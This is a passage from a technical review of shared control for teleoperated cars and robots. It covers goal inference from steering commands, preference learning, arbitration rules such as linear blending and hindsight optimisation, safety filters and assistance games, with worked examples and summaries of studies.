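This argument has a gap because $n$ differs from drive to drive and depends on the evidence itself. Wald's equation fills it by showing that, if the commands are independent and equally informative, the average total evidence at stopping equals the average number of commands multiplied by $D$. The argument also requires the total to stop close to the threshold, and *Wald-Kernel* (2015) explains that this requires each command's evidence to be small compared with the threshold.

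### From 1.2 seconds to half a minute

Suppose that the operator's sideways velocity follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma = 0.1$ m/s, and that its mean is $\mu_1$ for P1 and $\mu_2$ for P2. The divergence is then

$$D = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Starting from an even belief, 95% certainty requires odds of 19 to 1, and $\log 19$ is 2.94. With KTH's steps of 0.2 seconds, the formula gives:

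| Difference between the means | Information per command | Steps to 95% | Time to 95% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.5 | 6 | 1.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.125 | 24 | 4.7 s | 7.4 s |
| 0.02 m/s | 0.02 | 147 | 29 s | 46 s |

Because the difference is squared, inference takes 25 times as long when the difference is five times smaller. Raising the required certainty from 95% to 99% increases the time by only 56%.

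The figures are approximate. The last command usually pushes the total past the threshold, which raises the average number of steps, while about one drive in twenty reaches the threshold for the wrong bay, which lowers it. The true average is nearly 7 steps in the top row, where the first effect is stronger, and about 140 steps in the bottom row, where the second is stronger.

More goals also slow inference, though not by much. With $H$ possible goals and an acceptable error rate of $\delta$, *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) sets the threshold at $\log((H-1)/\delta)$. At a 5% error rate, the threshold is 3.0 with two goals and 5.2 with ten. The similarity of the goals matters more. Ten bays spread around a car park may be easier to tell apart than two next to each other.

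These calculations give the crossing time. The settling time is longer because a belief that has just passed 95% can easily fall back below it. Large reversals should be rare, however. If the observation model is right and the odds have reached 19 to 1 in favour of the true goal, the chance that they ever return to even is at most 1 in 19. A belief that keeps swinging between goals is therefore a sign that the model is wrong or that the operator is changing their mind.

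### Why real steering is less informative

An operator who is steering slightly too far left at one step is probably still doing so at the next, so the second command partly repeats the first. In the simplest model, each deviation from the mean carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the one before. Every command after the first then adds only

$$D \times \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With an illustrative $\rho = 0.8$, this is a ninth of $D$. The top row of the table would take about 45 steps instead of 6, or 9 seconds instead of 1.2, and the bottom row would take more than four minutes. Running the controller twice as fast wouldn't help, because commands closer together in time would resemble each other more.

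A controller that ignores the correlation will still reach 95% confidence after about six steps, but it will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The correlation causes both the slow inference and the false confidence, but only the slow inference is visible on the screen.

Designers may also slow belief updates on purpose. Genua and colleagues use smoothing that carries over a fifth of each old belief, so the odds between two objects can change by at most a factor of five in one update. If the new evidence favours one object by 0.3 to 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3, so the system takes longer to infer the goal.

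### When both routes are the same

If operators steer the same way whichever bay they want, $D$ is zero and no number of commands will distinguish the bays. A better algorithm cannot help, because the steering contains no information about the goal. Operators commonly steer the same way early in a drive, when the best routes to two bays often follow the same aisle.

Goal recognition researchers use a measure called *worst-case distinctiveness*, which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines as the largest number of steps someone can take before revealing their goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) calculates it for two goals by finding the longest opening sequence that plans for both share. If the routes to P1 and P2 share their first metre, a car moving at 0.3 m/s travels for 3.3 seconds before its route shows which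 one it is heading for.

Both papers are about changing the environment so that people reveal their goals sooner. In a car park, a designer could start the car nearer to where the routes divide, or mark separate lanes for the two bays. Where that isn't possible, the system has to use information other than the steering, such as the operator's answer to a question or which bay they usually pick.

The controller therefore tends to get very little information in the aisle and a lot at the fork. It reaches its threshold when the running total of $D$ is high enough, which may depend less on the inference method than on when the car gets to the fork.

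### Inference and elimination in the parking trial

Gao and colleagues report that in the KTH trial, where the operator was driving to P2, the beliefs oscillated for seven steps, from 1.2 to 2.6 seconds. The belief in P2 then rose, and after 4.6 seconds the safe control set for P1 was empty.

Gao and colleagues didn't set a threshold, so the trial has no official crossing or settling time for the belief. It probably settled no earlier than 2.6 seconds. After that, it could have given the controller useful information for at most two seconds before the geometry of the car park made the goal clear anyway.

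Eliminating goals the car can no longer reach is different from inferring which goal the operator wants. At 4.6 seconds, the controller could not have distinguished an operator who wanted P2 from one who had wanted P1 but missed the turning, and it would have been wrongly certain of P2 in the second case. This hardly matters for choosing a safe command, because P2 was the only task left on the controller's list. It matters a good deal if someone later uses the final belief to measure accuracy or to learn which bays the operator likes.

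The volume rule blurs the distinction further because it raises the belief in P2 as P1's safe control set shrinks. Some of the rise after 2.6 seconds may therefore have come from P1 being gradually ruled out, but a single drive to one bay is not enough to determine how much.

By this approximation, for inference to reach 95% in time, within 23 independent commands, the mean velocities for the two bays would have to differ by about 0.05 m/s, a sixth of the car's top speed. With a correlation of 0.8 between successive commands, the difference would have to be about 0.13 m/s. Operators' commands for the two bays might well differ by that much near a fork, but they would not on a straight approach.

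### Learning a trade-off from a detour

Some preferences outlast a single drive, so a controller can learn them from one drive and use them in the next. In 2018, Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas, in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, presented a way to learn how much an operator cares about an optional rule. Their robots have a hard task, which no human input can make them violate, and a soft task, which they should carry out if the cost is reasonable. For a route $R$, the total cost is

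$$C_\beta(R) = \text{travel cost} + \beta \times v(R)$$

where $v(R)$ measures how far the route violates the soft task. A robot with a high $\beta$ makes long detours to respect it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the noisy-rational model.)

The operator never states $\beta$. They simply take over and drive the robot along a route they like better, and the robot then looks for a $\beta$ that would make this route the best one. The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning called maximum-margin planning, and it repeats these steps:

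1. Find the route $\hat R_k$ that is best under the current estimate $\beta_k$. In this search, every step that differs from the operator's route gets a small discount, so the operator's route has to win by a clear margin.
2. Compare how much the two routes violate the soft task.
3. Update the estimate:

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k - \theta\,\big[\lambda\beta_k + v(R_h) - v(\hat R_k)\big]$$

4. Stop when $\beta$ changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

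Here $R_h$ is the operator's route, $\theta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $\beta$ from growing without limit. If the operator's route breaks the soft rule more than the robot's own plan does, the bracket is positive and $\beta$ falls. (The paper's instructions for carrying out the search give the discount to the operator's own steps, which contradicts its formula and looks like a slip.)

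Guo and colleagues state that the estimate converges to a value $\beta^*$ under which the operator's route is the best plan. This relies on the operator's route being the best one for some value of $\beta$ in the first place. With a constant step size, they give the bound

$$|\beta_k - \beta^*|^2 \le (1-\theta\lambda)^{k+1}\,|\beta_0 - \beta^*|^2 + \frac{\theta\,|\nabla\beta|_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

where $|\nabla\beta|_{\max}$ is the largest value of the bracket. The first term shrinks at every iteration if $\theta\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The second doesn't shrink at all, so the bound proves only that the estimate ends up near $\beta^*$. Smaller steps bring it nearer but take longer.

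The paper reports five results:

| Test | Starting $\beta$ | Learned $\beta$ | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numerical example (true value 15) | 0 | 13.4 | 8 |
| Larger numerical example (true value 15) | 0 | 16.5 | 12 |
| Simulated office robot making deliveries | 30 | 16.35 | 20 |
| Simulated office robot on patrol | 0 | 11.3 | 12 |
| Real TurtleBot robot on patrol | 0 | 1.58 | 15 |

The method takes little of the operator's time because each iteration is a calculation that doesn't require another drive. In the delivery simulation, the operator took over once, for 250 seconds, and drove through a corridor that the soft task specified the robot should avoid. All 20 iterations used that drive, and afterwards the robot itself planned to use the corridor. With the real robot, the operator drove for 78 seconds.

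Computation can be slower. On a 2018-era laptop, the small example took 3.8 seconds and the larger one took 2.5 minutes. Trying 200 candidate values of $\beta$ instead took 2 minutes for the small example and 37 minutes for the larger one.

The learned values in the first two rows differ from the true value of 15. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen because many values of $\beta$ make the same route the best. The error may change the robot's route only in a different environment. If respecting the soft rule in another building avoided one unit of violation but added 14 units of travel, a robot with $\beta = 15$ would make the detour, and one with $\beta = 13.4$ would break the rule. One intervention can therefore teach a robot to repeat the operator's choice without teaching it the preference behind that choice. None of the five tests measures how well the learned value works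 in a different place.

### Learning a list of destinations

In *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis* (2020), Ahlberg and Dimarogonas considered a robot and an operator with separate tasks, each without information about the other's task. The robot also has a set of safety rules. The operator's task is to visit certain areas, each before a deadline.

The robot starts by planning for its own task, and the operator steers it away whenever they want to visit somewhere else. At the end of the run, the robot finds the last area the operator steered it into. Since the operator stopped intervening there, reaching that area must have completed their task, so it must be one of their destinations. The robot updates its estimate of the operator's task to include reaching this area by the time it did in this run, then makes a new plan and starts another run. The process ends when the operator doesn't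 intervene for a whole run.

Each run with an intervention adds one destination, so by run $k+1$ at the latest, the robot has a plan that covers all $k$ destinations in the task. The proof assumes that the task stays the same throughout and that the operator intervenes only to improve the route for their own task, completes that task as well as possible in every run, and doesn't steer towards places the robot was going to visit anyway.

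Ahlberg and Dimarogonas give one simulated example, on a grid of 42 cells with four destinations:

| Run | What the robot adds to its estimate | True deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third destination, by time 16 | 15 |
| 2 | Fourth destination, by time 15 | 20 |
| 3 | First destination, by time 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Nothing, because the operator doesn't intervene | |

The robot never learns the second destination, because its own task already takes it there. It also gets every deadline wrong, because it uses the operator's arrival times as deadlines. Two of these deadlines are too early, which only makes the robot hurry, but the first is too late and would let it arrive late. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas count such an estimate as "similar" to the true task, so their convergence result applies to the destinations but not to the deadlines.

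If an operator ends a run by accidentally steering into an area, the robot will permanently treat that area as a destination, because no steering command can express that a visit is unnecessary. The researchers list removing destinations as future work. The study had no human participants, and real operators seem likely to break the method's assumptions fairly often, for example by taking over out of impatience.

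Needing three interventions to infer a preference is acceptable if a robot will make the same round every day. The inferred preference is of little use to a remote operator who sees a different car park on every shift, although a trade-off such as speed against clearance might still apply in a new car park.

### Making the operator's next move more revealing

The controller can also act to elicit informative commands instead of waiting for them. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) describes the classic method for choosing informative actions, the Chernoff test. At each step, the test chooses the action expected to best distinguish the most likely hypothesis from the others. It stops when the most likely hypothesis is sufficiently more likely than the second. The standard version assumes that every action helps at least a little to distinguish every pair of hypotheses.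 A modified version drops this assumption by occasionally choosing an action at random.

The test includes no penalty for gathering information. In a comparison in *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023), it always switches on every available sensor because more data leads to a faster decision. A parking controller built on the same principle would ask the operator a question at every step.

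Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, limit this by intervening only when the belief is spread over several goals. Their robot then moves to a nearby position where the person's next input should be as revealing as possible. For each position $s$, it calculates the expected information

$$I(s) = \sum_g b(g)\; D\big(p(u \mid g, s)\,\big\|\,p(u \mid s)\big)$$

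where $p(u \mid s)$ is the overall probability of input $u$ when the goal is unknown. The robot also subtracts a penalty for positions far from the likely goals.

If two bays are equally likely, learning for certain which one the operator wants provides one bit of information. At the point in the aisle where 60% of operators heading for one bay and 15% of those heading for the other turn left, the next command provides 0.16 bits on average. At a fork where 95% of each group turn towards their own bay, it provides 0.71 bits. Moving the car to the fork would therefore be a good way to find out what the operator wants.

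Nine people tested the method by moving a simulated point to one of three or four goals. They used a sip-and-puff device, a breath-operated switch for people with severe motor impairments, which could control only one direction of movement at a time. The person and the robot took turns. The robot used its turns either to make moves meant to reveal the person's goal or, in the comparison condition, to move towards the most likely goal. With the revealing moves, participants needed fewer turns, switched direction less often and finished sooner. The robot also had higher confidence in the right goal, so it gave stronger help.

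The participants noticed less of a benefit. Their workload scores did not differ significantly, at 32.75 with the revealing moves and 34.45 without. Moves that help reveal the goal don't always lead towards it. Participants thought the robot inferred their goal faster with these moves, but was better at helping them move towards the goal without them.

Taking turns would be awkward on a road, because people handed over control by giving no command for about two seconds and couldn't interrupt the robot's turn. There was also more to gain from taking turns in the study, since a sip-and-puff device conveys far less than a steering wheel. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation* describes a related project that instead builds the search for information into the robot's motion planning, so that the robot can learn about the goal while it moves.

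In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), eight participants operating a real robot arm could press a button to make the system choose the direction of control that would best reveal their goal. This significantly reduced the total number of button presses with a set of head-operated switches, but with a joystick the extra requests cancelled out the saving. Completion times didn't improve with either device, and participants succeeded in 92.5% of trials with the option, compared with 97.9% without it.

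The computer took 2 to 2.5 seconds to answer each request for a direction of movement that would reveal the user's goal. Only half of the participants found the system user-friendly, although most preferred having it. Several requested such a direction and then immediately switched to another, so the robot learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall suspect that these participants didn't understand how their movements were supposed to help.

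### When a question is worth the interruption

The controller can also learn the operator's goal by asking, which, unlike a nudge, doesn't move the car. Asking makes sense only if the answer would change what the controller does. As long as the same command suits both parking bays, the controller can wait to ask.

Whether the controller should ask the operator for the goal or infer it from the steering depends on how long the operator takes to answer, how long the steering would take to reveal the goal, and how long both bays will remain within reach. Suppose that an answer takes three seconds and that bay P1 will be out of reach in 4.6 seconds. If the mean velocities for the two bays differ by 0.1 m/s and the commands are independent, the steering will reveal the goal in 1.2 seconds, and a question would only distract the operator. If they differ by 0.02 m/s, the steering would take 29 seconds,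 so the controller should ask at once. If it waits two seconds before asking, the answer will arrive after five seconds, when P1 is already out of reach.

Confirming a guess is quicker for the operator than answering an open question, but a wrong guess interrupts them. CASPER, a system for robot arms, infers from camera images which skill the person wants to use on which object. Jia and colleagues note that it waits for the person to confirm before it acts. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a comparison with 12 users, some of whom complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The same users found that SAPS, another assistance system, often resisted their inputs. Eleven of the 12 preferred the study's proposed method, and the twelfth preferred to control the arm without help.

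A controller can reduce the number of wrong prompts by waiting until it is more certain. If its probabilities are accurate, one prompt in five will be wrong when it prompts at 80% certainty, and one in twenty at 95%. Waiting for 95% instead of 80% adds 0.6 seconds when the velocity difference is 0.1 m/s, which is worth the wait. At a difference of 0.02 m/s it adds almost 16 seconds, and the car would have passed the bay by then.

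## How the final command is chosen

A safe control set usually contains many commands, but the vehicle can carry out only one at a time. Arbitration is the rule that turns the operator's input and the controller's proposal into that command. Under some rules, the automation acts only when the operator's command is unsafe, while under others it helps steer throughout the drive.

### Correcting only unsafe commands

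In the KTH design, the car executes any command that is safe for at least one bay. If the command is safe for neither, Gao and colleagues' controller finds the nearest safe command for each bay. It divides the distance from the operator's command by the belief in that bay and picks the smaller result:

$$u_k = \arg\min_{i,\;u \in U_{i,k}} \frac{\|u - u_k^H\|}{b_k(i)}$$

For example:

| Bay | Distance to the nearest safe command | Belief | Distance divided by belief |
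|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.05 m/s | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| P2 | 0.08 m/s | 0.7 | 0.114 |

The controller corrects the command towards P2, although correcting it towards P1 would change it less. With these distances, the controller would choose P1 only if the belief in P1 were above 38%.

Because the belief has no effect until a command needs correcting, a wrong belief usually does little harm.

In a correction, however, a strong belief can turn a small mistake into a large change. Suppose the operator's command is 0.01 m/s from being safe for P1 and 0.2 m/s from being safe for P2, and the belief in P1 is 4%. Dividing each distance by its belief gives 0.25 for P1 and 0.21 for P2. The system chooses the lower result, so the car changes course sharply towards P2, although a correction of 0.01 m/s would have made the command safe for P1. If the beliefs keep shifting between goals, as they did for part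 of the KTH trial, successive corrections could also point towards different bays. Designers could reduce both problems by ignoring the belief whenever one of the corrections is very small.

This rule does not help an operator who steers poorly but safely. For example, someone who takes five attempts to line up with the narrow bay gets no help as long as none of the attempts is dangerous.

### Blending the operator's command with the automation's

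Linear blending gives continuous help by taking a weighted average. In the second KTH parking design, Jiang and colleagues calculate

$$\hat u = (1-\alpha)\,u^H + \alpha\,u^A$$

where $u^A$ is the automation's command, which follows the fastest route to the bay the car can reach soonest. If the operator steers 10 degrees left and the automation 20 degrees left, a weight of $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 12.5 degrees.

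The operator sets $\alpha$ during the drive, using the same wheel and pedals. At 0 the operator has full control, and at 1 the car parks itself. The controller therefore doesn't have to infer how much help the operator wants, but the operator has one more thing to adjust. Both people who tried the system gave the automation more weight in the middle and at the end of the task. The more experienced one also began with full automation.

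Guo and colleagues, in their 2018 design for mobile robots, instead made the weight depend on the distance to danger. Their robot always applies its own command in full and adds a share of the operator's:

$$u = u^A + \kappa(d)\,u^H, \qquad \kappa(d) = \frac{\rho(d-d_s)}{\rho(d-d_s)+\rho(\varepsilon+d_s-d)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest forbidden region, $d_s$ is a safety distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the width of a buffer beyond it. The function $\rho(s)$ is $e^{-1/s}$ for positive $s$ and zero otherwise, which makes the weight change smoothly. With a safety distance of half a metre and a buffer of one metre, the operator's share is:

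| Distance to the forbidden region | Share of the operator's command |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m or less | 0% |
| 0.75 m | 6% |
| 1 m | 50% |
| 1.25 m | 94% |
| 1.5 m or more | 100% |

The forbidden regions include obstacles and any other place from which the robot could no longer complete its hard task. At the edge of such a region, the operator's share is zero, so only the robot's own command acts. If that command points away from the region, as the safety proof assumes, the operator cannot push the robot in.

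The weight depends on where the robot is but not on which way the operator is steering. Close to a wall, the robot ignores a command to move away from the wall as completely as a command to hit it. With the settings above, an operator would have no influence anywhere inside a parking bay less than a metre wide. The safe control sets in the KTH car park are less restrictive because they rule out only dangerous commands. Gao and colleagues present their rule as an improvement on this one for much the same reason.

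Adding the commands also makes it awkward to stop the robot. When the operator lets go of the controls, the robot continues with its own plan, which is convenient if the plan is good. To stop it, the operator has to give a command that exactly cancels the robot's.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Many assistance systems predict a single goal and start to help once they are confident enough. Javdani and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and point out that confidence may come too late to be useful. Their alternative, hindsight optimisation, chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals:

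$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

$Q_g(x,u,a)$ is the cost of reaching goal $g$ if the person gives input $u$ and the robot then takes action $a$.

Suppose a car is approaching a fork, with bay P1 on the left and bay P2 on the right. Turning now adds no delay if the operator wants the bay on that side, but adds three seconds if they want the other one. Going straight on for a moment adds one second either way. With a belief of $p$ in P1, the expected delay is $3(1-p)$ seconds for turning left and one second for going straight on. The controller should therefore turn left only if $p$ is above 2/3. If turning the wrong way added ten seconds, $p$ would have to be above 0.9. The confidence threshold follows from the delays, so the designers don't have to pick one.

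The method is named for its simplifying assumption that the goal will become known at the next step. This makes each cost fast to calculate, but it also means that the robot never acts to find out the goal. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person gives inputs all the time anyway.

Hindsight optimisation was tested on robot arms against a blending method that gave more help as the robot's hand approached the nearest object. In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up three objects. They finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and used the joystick less. They still tended to prefer blending, although the difference was not statistically significant.

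In the second, harder study, participants used a joystick to line up a fork with one of three bites of food, and could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The 22 people included in the analysis succeeded significantly more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or direct control, and were also faster. This time, they also ranked hindsight optimisation above blending. A fully automatic arm was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

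Blending did badly because it helped during only 31% of the task. It gave no help until it was confident of the goal, which first happened after 29.4 seconds on average. Hindsight optimisation could help straight away with the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, because this came at the beginning and was the same for all three bites.

The benefit therefore depends on whether the difficult part of a task comes before or after the routes divide. In a car park, both routes share the drive along the aisle, which most operators find easy. The difficult part is entering the bay, and by then the goal is usually clear, so hindsight optimisation would probably help a parking operator less than it helped people with the fork.

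### More help as the belief sharpens

Genua and colleagues' predictive controller sets the amount of help according to how uncertain the inference is. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Dividing by the highest possible value for $n$ goals gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_g b(g)\log b(g)$$

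The automation's weight is $1-\hat H$. For two parking bays, this would give:

| Belief in the likelier bay | Weight of the automation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 71% |
| 99% | 92% |

The weight also depends on the number of goals on the list. With six goals, a belief of 90% in one and 2% in each of the others gives the automation a weight of 73% instead of 53%.

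The controller plans ten steps ahead. Leaving out a term for the hand's orientation, it looks for positions $p$ that minimise

$$\hat H\,\|p-p_H\|^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_g b(g)\,\|p-g\|^2$$

where $p_H$ is the position the operator is asking for. It must also respect speed limits and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. If none of these limits matters, the best position is

$$p = \hat H\,p_H + (1-\hat H)\sum_g b(g)\,g$$

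This is again a weighted average of the operator's position and the average position of the goals. The controller therefore uses linear blending, with a weight that changes automatically and constraints that can override the weighted average.

In their robot-arm study with 20 people, Genua and colleagues compared this controller with two earlier predictive controllers. One was given the goal in advance but left the operator in full control until the arm was close to the goal. The other set its weights according to the distance to each object.

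| Average per object | New controller | Controller that knew the goal | Distance-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

The controller that inferred the goal did better than the one that was given it (second column), presumably because it started helping earlier. Its inference reached 90% confidence after an average of 2.6 seconds, and the automation's average weight was 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the controller that was given the goal. However, participants rated the two about equally. The study had no condition without assistance, so it doesn't show how much any of the three methods helped.

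The results come from a slow arm surrounded by a few fixed objects, and they may not carry over to a vehicle. An arm can hover while the belief settles, but a car in traffic may not be able to wait. A confident mistake is also harder for the operator to escape than in the KTH design, where the controller would execute their first safe command in full. If the belief in the wrong bay reaches 99%, the operator's weight is only 8%, and they have to keep steering the other way until the belief changes.

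### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose an obstacle 30 centimetres wide lies 30 centimetres ahead of the KTH car, which is driving straight at the obstacle's middle at 0.3 m/s. The operator steers left at a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s, and the automation steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would move the car 20 centimetres to the side before it reached the obstacle, enough to clear it. If the two commands are weighted equally, the sideways speeds cancel out and the car hits the obstacle.

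The car needs a sideways speed of at least 0.15 m/s to clear the obstacle, even without any disturbance, so every blend that gives the automation between 12.5% and 87.5% of the weight ends in a collision. Better goal inference would not help, because the operator and the automation may be heading for the same bay by different routes.

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) criticized linear blending in general. If the weights are similar, the average of two safe routes may be unsafe. If the automation has nearly all the weight, it overrides even an operator's good choices. If the operator has nearly all of it, they get no help.

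Trautman traces the problem to the assumption that there is only one good route. Linear blending gives the best compromise if the operator's likely routes and the automation's acceptable routes each form a single bell curve. If there are good routes on both sides of an obstacle, at least one distribution has two peaks, and the average may fall in the gap between them. Trautman states as a theorem that blending is then suboptimal for a combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. This is slightly too strong, since he acknowledges that blending still works if the operator's favourite route is close to the automation's.

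His alternative keeps all the good routes and scores each one by how good it is and how well it agrees with the operator. In a simplified version, the score of a route $r$ is

$$\text{score}(r) = q_r\; e^{-(h-r)^2/2\gamma}$$

where $q_r$ is the automation's rating, $h$ is the operator's likely route, and $\gamma$ determines how much disagreement the system tolerates. Suppose that the automation rates the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. The operator is going left, the two routes are 0.4 metres apart, and $\gamma$ is 0.04. The left-hand route scores 0.4 and the right-hand one 0.08. The car goes left, along a route that the automation considers second best but safe.

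Trautman also objects to systems that infer a goal from the operator's inputs, plan a route to it and then average the route with those inputs. This uses the same evidence twice. Genua and colleagues' controller does this, since the joystick affects both the belief and the position $p_H$. Designers can partly compensate by tuning the weights in experiments, but weights tuned for one task may be wrong for another.

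Trautman reported no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, later researchers applied the probabilistic approach to wheelchairs. The paper criticises the simplification of this approach to linear blending, which ignores that users may have several routes in mind and change their behaviour over time.

### Filtering the blend, or not blending at all

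One reply to Trautman is to check the command after blending, as Jiang and colleagues do with a safety filter. If the blended command is outside every safe control set, the filter replaces it with the command from the inferred bay's set that is closest to the operator's original input.

The filter prevents the collision but doesn't resolve the disagreement between the operator and the automation. With the simple KTH model, it would accept the blended command until the car was six centimetres from the obstacle, because until then the car could still avoid it. The filter would then choose commands close to the operator's, so the car would slow down and slide out to the left. If it chose commands close to the blend instead, the car would stop one centimetre from the obstacle while the operator and the automation were both commanding it to go round. A real car cannot slide sideways and might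 have to reverse in either case.

The other rules resolve the disagreement differently. In Guo and colleagues' design, the operator's share falls to zero as the robot approaches the obstacle, so the robot goes right. Genua and colleagues' constraint keeps the planned positions away from the obstacle, but the average still points straight at it. The solver might steer the robot round either side or leave it stuck in front.

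Hindsight optimisation should avoid the problem, because it averages the costs of each possible action instead of averaging the actions. However, Javdani and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments that moves the arm towards all the goals in proportion to their probability and adds this movement to the person's own. Their cost function also left out obstacles, so this version could steer straight at an obstacle between the two most likely goals.

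A more thorough reply is to drop the automation's proposal and look for the safe command closest to the operator's. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when the safe region has holes. In the example above, the operator's left turn is already safe, so the vehicle would carry it out unchanged.

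The difficulty is that a region with an obstacle in the middle is not convex, which means that a straight line between two safe points may pass through an unsafe one. Standard solvers are fast and reliable only for convex regions. Chaubey and colleagues therefore describe each rectangular obstacle by its four sides. The vehicle is safe if it is beyond at least one of them, and each of these four areas is convex. For each side $j$ of obstacle $i$, the solver uses a variable $p_{i,j}$ that can only be 0 or 1:

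$$T_{i,j}^\top x - t_{i,j} \le M\,p_{i,j}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_{i,j} \le 3$$

The left-hand side of the first inequality is zero or negative when the position $x$ is beyond that side of the obstacle. $M$ is a large number, so the inequality has no effect when $p_{i,j}$ is 1. The second inequality requires at least one of the four variables to be 0, which keeps the vehicle beyond at least one side. The solver can choose a different side at every step, so the operator can go round the obstacle whichever way they like.

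With five obstacles, there are 20 of these variables and about a million combinations. The solver rarely has to try them all, and took an average of 1.81 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor. The worst case still doubles with every added variable, which could be a problem on a crowded street.

To ensure that a safe command will also exist later, Chaubey and colleagues calculate an invariant set for each side of each obstacle and combine the sets. As with the intersected sets in the KTH parking trees, this step needs further justification, because a command that avoids one obstacle may not avoid the next. This problem may well not affect their own examples, because the obstacles are aligned with the two axes and the model treats movement along each axis separately.

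In their main study, 66 people used a joystick to guide a simulated robot past five obstacles to a series of goals. With the assistance, nobody had a collision, and people finished significantly faster than without it, even though the researchers counted only collision-free stretches of the unassisted runs. One participant said the assistance made them choose shorter and more aggressive routes. People who had used the assistance first were slower when they later worked without it, which may be a sign of reliance.

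The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm, which moved a 19-millimetre peg through passages 32 millimetres wide. It stayed clear of the walls in five trials. Both tests had fixed obstacles in known positions.

This method does not infer a goal. If the operator steers straight at the middle of an obstacle, going left and going right may require equally large corrections, and the solver's choice is arbitrary. The KTH rule can use the belief to choose a side in such cases. Combining the two seems promising. The 2025 solver would find the safe commands on each side, and the rule would use the belief to choose between them only when the operator's command needs correcting.

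### Choosing a way out

Some safety filters accept the operator's command only if a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, would still work afterwards. This is much easier than calculating every safe command, but it makes the filter too strict. If the only backup is braking, the filter will block a fast approach to an obstacle even when the vehicle could easily steer round it.

Several backups make the filter less strict, but something has to choose among them. Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023), in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, based the choice on what the driver seems to prefer. They used a remotely driven robot on tracks with three ways of escaping from an obstacle:

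- turn away from it and drive forwards
- drive straight away from it without turning
- turn towards it and reverse

A neural network takes in the last 0.75 seconds of the robot's movement, the driver's commands and the distance to danger, and scores the three manoeuvres. The filter uses the highest-scoring one. For the training data, the driver pressed a button during each drive to show which manoeuvre was right at that moment.

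The network picked the right manoeuvre 97% of the time. This probably overstates its accuracy, because the 19,000 data points were recorded about a twentieth of a second apart, over roughly 16 minutes of driving, and neighbouring points are almost identical. The obstacle was a single traffic cone. Janwani and colleagues report that their system never kept the driver from reaching a goal, while some of the backups did when used alone.

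Their method of limiting the harm from a wrong inference is more convincing. Before switching to a new manoeuvre, the filter checks that the manoeuvre would also keep the robot safe if it started from the robot's current position. A mistake by the network can therefore make the robot annoying to drive but shouldn't make it hit the cone. The same approach could suit a remotely driven car that can either brake in its lane or pull over, if the car's software can check both options in time.

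### Treating assistance as a game

Most of these methods assume that the operator steers as though the automation weren't there. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2016 in their work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now often call an assistance game. The operator and the controller are players that receive the same reward, but only the operator knows what the reward depends on, which in the parking example is the intended bay. A solution includes a strategy for each player, so it covers both how the operator should steer and how the controller should respond.

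This adds communication to the problem. An operator who understands how the controller infers their goal might turn left earlier and more sharply than necessary to show that they want P1. This would be slightly worse if they were driving alone, but it works better with the controller because the help arrives sooner. The controller might also go straight on for a moment so that the operator can show which bay they want.

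It also changes what counts as evidence, because the probability of a command now depends on what the automation is doing as well as on the goal. Suppose the controller is 90% certain that the operator wants P2 and has begun to turn towards it when the operator brakes. If 5% of operators who want P2 would brake at this point, compared with 60% of those who want P1, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for P2 by 1/12. The odds fall from 9 to 0.75, which lowers the probability of P2 to 43%. A controller that treated the braking as a disturbance would keep turning towards P2.

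The first study by Javdani and colleagues contains some evidence that people adapt to assistance. Some participants who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and gave just enough input to direct it to the right object. Participants who preferred blending often fought the robot's movements. The inference used a model in which both groups steered as if they had no assistance.

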